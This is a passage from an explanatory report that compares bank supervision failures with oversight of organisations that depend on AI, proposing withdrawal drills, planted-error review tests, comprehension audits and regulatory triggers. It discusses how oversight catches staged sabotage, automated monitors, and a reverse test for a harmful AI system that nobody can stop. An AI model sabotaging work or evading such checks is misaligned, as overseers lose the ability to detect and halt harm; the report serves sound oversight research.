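The survey would be easy to improve. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "below 1 percent" or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. A larger sample was clearly possible, since Anthropic (2025) had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers the previous August about how AI was changing their work. METR also wanted evidence that would change earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

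Agreeing on what an indicator means can be harder than measuring it. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain from AI would have to be roughly ten times larger before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double once AI made researchers' labour about five times as fast. If the two measures of productivity are comparable, a fourfold gain is far from the threshold on Anthropic's estimate but quite close to it on Redwood's. A better survey of staff would not settle this, because the disagreement is over how large a gain would double progress.

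Better access helps only partly. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia, METR put the speed-up at about two times, but even with this access it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

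### Most alarms would be false

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of organisations are heading for a serious failure in the next year. An indicator sounds an alarm for 80 percent of them, and also for 10 percent of the organisations that are fine. Among 1,000 organisations, 20 are heading for failure and 16 of those set off the alarm. So do 98 of the 980 sound ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

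16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14 percent

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for AI because there is no record of past failures to calculate them from. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, and would be two-thirds if 20 percent of the organisations were heading for failure.

A supervisor with two such indicators can combine them in different ways. The next table assumes that their errors are independent.

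| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Both indicators must sound | 13 | 10 | 57% | 7 |
| Either indicator is enough | 19 | 186 | 9% | 1 |

Requiring both indicators to signal a problem removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses a third of the failures. In practice it would remove fewer false alarms, because indicators are often wrong for the same reason. For example, if a company bought a good automated checker, comments per change and minutes per review would both fall, and both would raise false alarms. It makes more sense to combine indicators that rely on different evidence, such as minutes per review and the number of defects that a second reviewer finds.

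An alarm that is wrong six times out of seven can still be useful. When it goes off, the estimated chance of failure rises from 2 percent to 14 percent, and when it doesn't, the estimate falls to less than half a percent. A 14 percent chance would justify an inspection of a few days, but not shutting a company down. However, people who have investigated six false alarms may ignore the seventh alarm, and checking more often makes this worse by producing more false alarms. If the indicator gave an independent reading every quarter, about a third of sound organisations would set it off at least once a year.

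### Critical slowing down

A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then abruptly turn murky. Ecologists have studied a warning sign for such changes that might work without a detailed understanding of the system. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *Nature*, 2009) reviewed the evidence. Researchers can look for this slowing without disturbing the lake themselves, because weather and other chance events disturb it all the time.

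The simplest model of such a system is

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + random shock

Here x is the distance from the normal state, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. As the system loses its ability to recover, a rises towards 1. Each measurement then becomes more like the one before, so the *autocorrelation*, which equals a in this model, rises. The swings also get larger, because the variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a². The variance of x is 1.3 times that of the shocks if half of each disturbance remains after a week, and 5.3 times if 90 percent remains.

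Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings raised serious objections to the method in two 2012 papers. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, they pointed out that researchers often tested it on historical records chosen because a collapse had occurred. A system can also collapse through an unlucky run of shocks without having approached a tipping point. When Boettiger and Hastings simulated such systems and kept only the runs that collapsed, the usual statistics gave too many false warnings. A supervisor who looked for slowing down only in the records of failed companies would make the same mistake. In *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions*, they showed that supervisors of any such system can reduce missed warnings only by accepting more false alarms, and that the available data may be too sparse to keep either low.

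A system can also reach a tipping point without slowing down first, or slow down and never reach one. A sudden large shock, such as the bankruptcy of an AI supplier, gives no statistical warning in the data of the supplier's customers.

AI data could currently support the method in only a few places. The method needs many regular measurements of a system that changes slowly, but AI companies replace their models and tools every few months. A supervisor could not reliably tell an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.8 with twelve monthly figures, but could with about 250 daily figures if nothing else changed that year.

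The most promising early indicator is probably the queue for code review, which takes longer to return to normal after busy days as reviewers near full capacity. Companies already have the daily records needed to measure this. But the signal disappears if reviewers start to read faster, so an analyst would have to track both the queue and the minutes spent per review.

Recovery times are a useful indicator of dependence on AI even when there is no tipping point. When the claims office first cut its staff, it would have needed two and a half days to catch up after a half-day outage. Once employees were out of practice, it would have needed three, and it now needs a little over four. This trend is a warning that takes no extra effort to track, but it badly understates the problem. Catching up after a half-day outage can never take more than five days, however dependent the office becomes, while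 recovering from a month without AI would already take most of a year.

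## Stress tests for dependence on AI and for oversight

An insurer can learn how it would cope without AI by staging part of a month-long outage under controlled conditions, rather than waiting for a real one. Bank supervisors likewise chose to simulate severe recessions. Their experience shows how to build a stress test and how a badly chosen one can give false reassurance.

### From scenario to remaining capital

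A bank stress test starts with a hypothetical scenario for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other conditions over the next few years. The bank or its supervisor then estimates how many borrowers would default, how much income the bank would still earn, and how much its securities would gain or lose. Adding the resulting profit or loss to the bank's starting capital gives the capital it would have left, which the supervisor compares with a required minimum.

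Suppose a bank has 60 in loans, 30 in government bonds with a duration of 6, and 10 in cash. It has 8 in capital and must hold at least 4.5. In a severe recession, it loses 5 percent of its loans, or 3, and earns 1.5 from everything else. Whether its bonds gain or lose value depends on which way interest rates move.

| Recession in which | Loan losses | Other income | Change in value of bonds | Capital left if bonds count at market value | Capital left if the bank holds them to maturity |
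|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates fall by 1 point | −3 | +1.5 | +1.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Rates rise by 3 points | −3 | +1.5 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

When capital is measured at market value, the bank passes the test easily if rates fall and fails badly if they rise. Under held-to-maturity accounting, it passes in both cases. A supervisor can therefore miss interest-rate risk by testing a fall in rates instead of a rise, or by testing a rise but measuring capital in a way that leaves out the loss.

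A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works back to the shocks that would cause it. This bank can lose 5 before its capital drops below the minimum (8 plus 1.5, minus 4.5). If bonds are counted at market value, a rate rise of about 2.8 points would cause that loss without any recession. So would losses on 8.3 percent of its loans with no change in rates, or the original loan losses combined with a rise of only 1.1 points. Managers can use these results without forecasting rates, because they only need to decide whether they can rule out a three-point rise, which would push capital below the minimum.

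The earlier calculation of the invented bank's run threshold used the same kind of reasoning. It started from insolvency and worked back to the share of deposits that would have to leave to cause it.

### Shocks that the authorities did not test

In February 2022 the Federal Reserve published the scenario for that year's stress test of large banks. In that scenario, unemployment climbed to 10 percent, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. The next month the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Its main scenario for 2023 was another in which unemployment reached 10 percent, and short-term rates fell from about 4 percent to almost zero.

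These choices were reasonable because the tests focused largely on loan losses, which are worst in recessions, when central banks usually cut rates. In 2023 the Federal Reserve did add an exploratory shock with rising rates, but it applied the shock only to the trading books of the largest and most complex banks.

Silicon Valley Bank took neither test, since its first was not due until 2024. The main scenarios would probably not have exposed its problem anyway, because they assumed falling rates, which would have increased the value of its bonds and reduced its income. Its managers already feared lower income when they removed the bank's hedges, so a test could have encouraged that decision.

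UK authorities examined the effects of a rise in interest rates, but the rise they considered turned out to be too small. Many British pension funds had borrowed against their government bonds, known as gilts, to buy more of them, so that their assets would move in line with the pensions they owed. When interest rates rise, gilts lose value and the lenders demand more collateral. In 2018 the Bank of England considered whether investors could meet these demands if rates suddenly rose by one percentage point.

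In September 2022, after the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points within days. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to new demands for collateral. On 28 September, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts, and it eventually bought about £19 billion.

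Testing for a rise of one percentage point had been reasonable, since the actual rise in yields over four days was more than twice the largest since 2000. But history was a poor guide because the funds' own selling pushed yields up further. A test that fixes the size of the shock in advance and checks each fund separately leaves out this effect.

Newer scenarios are more varied. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, describes one in which a breakdown in trade causes inflation to rise sharply and UK output to fall sharply. Banks still learn from any published scenario which shock to prepare for, which is one reason to run reverse tests as well.

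### The British debate about AI stress tests

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of British MPs, called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. It made this recommendation in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said the Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and was building AI into its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. Bruce (2026), in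 *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

The plans have since become more concrete. In a July letter to Hillier, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), said the Bank's tests would probably need to focus more on disruption that hits many firms at once and spreads through shared technology suppliers. He was writing about cyberattacks, but an AI outage could spread in the same way.

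| Exercise | What goes wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operational stress test, 2026 | A cloud provider and other suppliers fail | Under way, with findings due in summer 2027 |
| Industry simulation | A global cloud provider fails | Held in October 2026 |
| Exercise for the authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Operational stress test, 2027 | Frontier AI causes cyber incidents and disrupts services | Planned |
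| Next system-wide market exercise | Possibly turmoil caused by AI | Undecided in October 2026 |

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the first exercise, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the next three. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports the last, based on unnamed sources. It also reports that the current system-wide exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

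The 2026 operational test comes closest of these exercises to testing deployment dependence, because a firm that loses its cloud provider may also lose its AI. But firms take part voluntarily, and in the 2024 version the Bank asked them to *model* the effects of a disruption. An insurer that models its fallback will probably assume its staff would cope better than they would in a real outage. None of the exercises, as announced, would measure whether staff can work without AI or whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

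The Bank is also studying whether AI trading agents could all sell at once. In June it joined the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a simulation called Project Logos. AI agents based on language models will manage portfolios in an artificial market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers plan to compare them with traders that follow simple rules, find out what makes the agents act alike, and test whether acting alike makes a crisis worse.

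Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran classic experiments on herding with AI agents in place of people. Their preliminary results suggest that the agents herded less than people did, which is reassuring about agents copying one another. But agents built on the same model could still act alike without copying, because they respond to the same news in the same way.

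Bank runs are a related worry. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a November warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits within two days, even though they had to hear the news and decide what to do. Software that manages cash for thousands of companies could move deposits much faster. Such software is not yet common. In a survey published in October, only 2 percent of financial firms said they had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

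### Three tests for AI

Organisations would need other tests to find out how far they depend on AI and how well they oversee it. The pass marks in these three example tests are invented, and a hospital or an AI company would have to adapt them.

| | Withdrawal drill | Review surge test | Reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI system disappears for 20 working days | Reviewers' workload doubles for two weeks | An AI system is doing harm and nobody can stop it |
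| Procedure | Some staff do real work without AI for two days | An auditor plants harmless errors in work awaiting review | A team works back to the events that could lead there |
| Measurement | Accuracy, and the projected backlog of urgent work | Share of planted errors caught, before and during the surge | Smallest number of ordinary events that would be enough |
| Pass mark | 90 percent of decisions correct, and never more than two days' urgent work waiting | At least 70 percent both times | Three or more |

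### Working without the AI

The claims office described earlier has 20 employees and receives 1,000 claims a day, of which 400 are urgent. If the office switched off its AI for all employees for two days, it would need more than three weeks to catch up. If only five employees worked without AI for those two days, the office would fall about 420 claims behind and could catch up in a little over four days, the same as after an ordinary half-day outage.

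The drill would measure how many claims each person completes by hand and how many decisions are correct. The insurer can use these figures to project the backlog in a longer outage. Suppose staff start at 8 claims a day each and improve steadily to 20 over 30 working days. The urgent backlog would exceed 800, which is two days' work, on the fourth day and reach almost 3,300 by the twentieth. If the insurer could move to another supplier after two days, the backlog would peak at about 470 and the insurer would pass the test.

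The result therefore depends mostly on whether the switch works, so the drill should include sending real claims to the backup. It should also cover software that several AI systems share, since OpenAI's July shutdown of one such service disrupted many kinds of training at once. A single insurer can't test whether the backup supplier could serve every customer that switched to it on the same day. Testing that requires an industry-wide exercise, like those the Bank of England runs.

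It is also hard to tell from two days of practice how fast people would improve over six weeks, so a few employees should occasionally work by hand for longer. The insurer would have to block other AI tools during the drill, because staff might use them anyway, as some people did in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment.

Airlines have dealt with a similar dependence on automation for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. After flight data showed an increase in handling errors, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Pilots practise the more dangerous emergencies in simulators.

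In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display. This suggests that a drill made up of easy claims could be misleading, because staff might remember how to fill in the form but have forgotten how to spot a suspicious claim.

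Regular drills would also help maintain the skills they measure. An insurer that has each employee work without AI for two days every few months gives its staff some practice as well as testing them.

### Planting errors in the review queue

A company can't easily tell how many flaws its reviewers miss, because it doesn't know how many there were, but it can plant some and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. For code review, an auditor could insert a filter that removes the wrong records or a safety check that never runs. The auditor would keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the code goes into use.

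Among other metrics, Chan and colleagues propose testing whether oversight catches staged sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mostly tests automated monitors, whereas the surge test measures how people perform. A company that uses automated reviewers should keep separate records of what the software catches and what people catch, so that it can see which errors get past both.

To create the surge, the company could give half its reviewers other work for two weeks, which would double the load on the rest. The overloaded reviewer from the earlier example spends only 24 minutes on each change and catches 47 percent of serious flaws. With twice as many changes, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each and catch about 28 percent, failing both parts of the test. A reviewer who normally spends an hour on each change catches 80 percent, but would catch only 55 percent if the extra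 work cut that time to 30 minutes.

The second reviewer can still pass by refusing to rush. With the original workload of 112 changes a month, about 32 would be waiting at the end of the two weeks. The test therefore also shows whether managers will tolerate a queue or soon start asking for quicker approvals.

Planting too many errors would spoil the result, because reviewers who meet them all day will probably become more alert than usual. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for objects in images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If one change in every 20 contained a planted error, a reviewer who handles 282 changes a month would see only about 14 planted errors, too few to judge one person. Seven such reviewers would see about 100, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within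 about ten percentage points.

Even so, planting errors takes less work than looking for natural flaws, which meant re-examining 500 approved changes to find about ten. The weakness is that the auditor chooses the errors, and reviewers may be good at catching those but bad at catching the ones an AI system makes. The planted errors should therefore copy real ones that the company discovered late.

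### When nobody can step in

To stop a harmful AI system, somebody has to notice the harm, know what to shut down, and have the authority and the means to do it. The reverse test looks for events that would leave nobody able to meet one of these requirements.

Suppose only two engineers at an AI company know how to shut down the software that coordinates its agents. One of them resigns. The other usually asks an AI assistant to read the system's logs, but the company has just suspended the assistant because it may be part of the problem. These two ordinary events have left nobody able to act safely, so the company fails the test. Since the company would naturally suspend its AI systems in this kind of emergency, a single resignation is enough to make it fail.

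The test could also reveal that the company is able to stop the system but is too dependent on it to do so. An insurer that has failed the withdrawal drill may know that its AI is making unfair decisions and still keep it running for weeks, because it could process almost no claims without it. Dependence on AI can therefore weaken oversight even if every reviewer is excellent.

Bailey's letter mentions that a firm could practise rebuilding a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum level of service. Either would let managers shut down a suspect system sooner.

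A reverse stress test can find only the causes of failure that the team thinks of, and the people who built a system may be the least likely to think of ways it could fail. Silicon Valley Bank's managers could have asked what would make their customers' investors all advise withdrawing deposits on the same day. Once someone asked, a fairly obvious answer would have been an announcement that the bank had taken a large loss and urgently needed capital.

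### Comprehension audits

The surge test shows whether reviewers catch errors, but reviewers can catch errors without understanding the system as a whole. To check that understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which staff at an AI company would have to show an independent auditor, without AI help, that they understand work they approved.

An audit covers a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a different training method or a finished experiment. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes, most of them written by AI. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it.

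The auditors keep track of the company's plans, code and experiments, and can do only a limited number of audits. They choose some contributions for being important or new, some because they seem to have had little review, and some at random. They then read the code, results and records without telling the team. Unless they picked a contribution at random, they can drop it if the risk seems low or the records show that people were closely involved, and they explain why in a short report.

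The team finds out only when the auditors schedule a meeting. The meeting must take place before anyone would have time to learn the material from scratch. If it is late, the company must treat the contribution as failed until the meeting takes place.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors must disclose anything they learned later.

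Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team that has built software to test different versions of a model and automatically pass the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, then says that the ranking excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The leader doesn't know whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though every code change had passed its automated tests and been reviewed.

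In a second example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run and never entered the problem in the bug tracker, but can explain exactly what happened and which causes were plausible. This passes, with recommendations, because poor judgment is different from not knowing what you built. Keeping the two separate makes the result easy to interpret, but a pass doesn't mean the work is good.

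### Grades and consequences

Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and a good but less deep understanding of the findings and their analysis.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or an expert has recently left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
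| Failure | One critical gap, or weak understanding of an important part | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the gap |

After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides. Individuals face no discipline, and audits don't count in their performance reviews, so people have less reason to bluff. If the expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would have the remaining staff stop building on it unless they learn it within about two months.

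### How many audits are enough

If a share p of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

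| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would reveal a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss an early one. At a 5 percent failure rate, all 17 would pass about 42 percent of the time. Auditors can improve their chances of catching an early loss by auditing where they see warning signs, but they then can't use those audits to estimate the failure rate for the whole company.

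The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognised only four in five, they would need 21 audits instead of 17, and 113 instead of 90. Failures probably cluster in particular teams, so auditors should spread the random audits across the company.

### Cost, rehearsal and independence

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would take two outside auditors about three months. They estimate the pilot would need roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access and teaching them how the company operates. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

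Finding eight suitable people would be harder. Auditors need about as much expertise as the staff they question, and most people with that expertise can work for the AI companies instead. Only a few organisations do this kind of work, and they depend on a handful of companies for access. A company might not invite back an auditor who fails an important release. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accrediting body oversee the auditors, that auditors rotate between teams, and ideally that the law require audits by someone the company didn't choose.

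Staff could also rehearse. Short notice makes this difficult, and unexpected follow-up questions help expose memorised answers. Some preparation would be useful, since an engineer who studies a system in case an auditor asks about it ends up understanding it. But staff may learn to predict which work the auditors will choose and neglect the rest, which is another reason to choose some of it at random.

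The pilot would also measure how often auditors agree when they grade separately, with a target of at least 90 percent. If it found few gaps, this could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit is too easy to pass, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot couldn't show which. Including a few mock audits of capable engineers who had no part in the work and had only a day to read about it could help distinguish the two. If these engineers also passed, the company would know that the audit was too easy.

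## How a warning leads to action

A failed drill or audit is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had known about its main weaknesses for months and were still drafting an informal enforcement action on the day it failed. One remedy is to decide in advance what must happen when a measure reaches a certain level, so that nobody has to build a case for acting while the risk grows.

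### A rule that forces regulators to act

In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay increased the eventual losses. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. The rule assigns each bank a category based on the worst of several capital ratios. The second column shows the 2022 levels for one of these ratios, core equity capital as a share of risk-weighted assets.

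| Category | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by making it sell shares or replace managers |
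| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators usually have 90 days to take over the bank |

At the end of 2022, this ratio was 12.1 percent at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, which held more than 98 percent of its assets in the bank. The parent and the bank had both stayed above their required minimums and buffers since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve, so the rule never required anyone to act.

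The ratio was high partly because it weights assets mainly by the chance of default. Government-backed bonds count for little or nothing, so the bank's assets of more than $200 billion were counted as about $113 billion. The ratio also left out losses on the bonds. Including the losses on available-for-sale securities would have lowered it to 10.4 percent, and also including those on held-to-maturity securities, with the same tax adjustment, would have lowered it to about 0.5 percent. The levels set in the rule were reasonable, but the bank's losses hardly affected the ratio that regulators compared with them.

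Jiang and colleagues estimated that US banks' losses were nearly as large as their capital, so a rule that counted every loss at market value could have forced regulators to restrict much of the banking system at once.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, favors adding triggers that don't depend on capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) suggests that these could be based on interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. Fast growth might also work as a trigger. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks.

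A rule could require action when a bank's unrealised losses exceed half its capital and most of its deposits are uninsured. Silicon Valley Bank would have met both conditions by the third quarter of 2022, when its unrealised losses equalled 110 percent of its capital. A rule with only one of these conditions would also have required action at many sound banks.

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider such triggers. It told Congress in 2023 that they had considered them but never added any. After that year's bank failures, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the triggers, and by February 2026 Congress had not acted.

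Regulators also have their own procedures for moving from criticism to enforcement. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating those procedures. In 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to "consider" stronger action whenever a bank has not corrected a problem by the end of an examination cycle. Under that instruction, examiners would have had to consider stronger action as early as 2019 at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, but they could still have decided to wait. The FDIC has said it intends to replace "consider" with "require".

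After the 2007–09 crisis, Congress passed a law meant to make regulators act earlier at large banks. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that other rules achieve much of the law's purpose, but acknowledged that they had not implemented substantive parts of it (regreport.info's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024)).

### Triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks

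Leading AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, policies that commit them to adding safeguards or holding a model back once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Capability thresholds can give earlier warning than a capital ratio, because a company can test a model before many people use it. But these tests cover only the model, and both AI exposures in this comparison also depend on the people who work with it.

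Bodkin and colleagues found that the conditions for a pause in published frameworks and proposals were mostly technical, such as dangerous-capability test results or evidence that a model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Some newer proposals add limits on computing power. None required a company to show that the responsible staff understood what they were building. A company could also let human review fall from 80 percent of code changes to 20, or become unable to work without its agents, and still not meet technical conditions like these. The insurer's claims system, for example, will probably never approach a dangerous-capability threshold, however much the office depends on it.

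Certification doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. Some industries do test people; nuclear reactor operators, for example, need a licence. But Bodkin and colleagues note that engineers understand the principles of reactors well, which is not yet true of large AI models.

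Precise thresholds can also miss the risk they are meant to catch. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was also a concrete red line, but it did not capture the bank's interest-rate risk.

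### Authority over suppliers and the firms that use them

Britain has a regime for suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them as *critical third parties*, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden confirmed that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by then.

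The Treasury has since designated nine companies as critical third parties. It began in July with four cloud providers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

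The list includes the cloud providers the committee wanted, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An official survey found that 53 percent of the high-materiality systems at UK financial firms already contain AI from outside suppliers (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That doesn't prove that any one developer is critical, since the AI may come from many suppliers. Designating a developer would also solve only part of the problem, because the regulators oversee particular services rather than whole companies, and each financial firm remains responsible for being able to operate without its suppliers.

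Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers, and financial firms must have tested plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. An insurer with such a plan would be well prepared for a drill in which its AI is withdrawn. The Act covers only finance, however, so it does not protect a hospital that depends on the same AI.

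For US banks, the gap is in regulators' long-standing guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because its models are wrong or it misuses them. Silicon Valley Bank's change to its deposit assumptions is an example. Sound practice includes documenting each model and tracking problems until someone fixes them. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the 2026 version of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers an old formula for scoring loans but not an AI agent that reads the applications. The agencies had a point, because detailed guidance could be out of date within months. By contrast, British regulators' 2023 principles apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Breeden.

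### Authority over AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. These duties concern harm a model could cause more than whether its users could manage without it. Article 14 comes closer to addressing oversight capacity, because it requires companies to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

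The firmest US rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York has passed a similar law. Neither state requires anyone to prove that staff understand AI-written code. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but there were no new federal laws by early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

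David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, would rather rely on product liability than on official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's strict liability rules begin on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court acts only after the harm. Liability is a poor substitute for a warning when a company hasn't noticed its own exposure.

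### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, values its benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. He does want to slow down. His main proposals are:

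- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
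- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

Several of these would apply before a model reaches the public, when weak oversight of AI research can already cause damage inside the company. The evaluators could also run comprehension audits or plant errors for reviewers to find, although Amodei's outline covers safety practices in general.

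An advantage of the waiting period over the power to block a model is that it starts automatically. Before blocking a model, officials would have to show that its risk was unacceptable, and they could wait too long for stronger proof, as bank examiners did. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the government should have the power to block models even though contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

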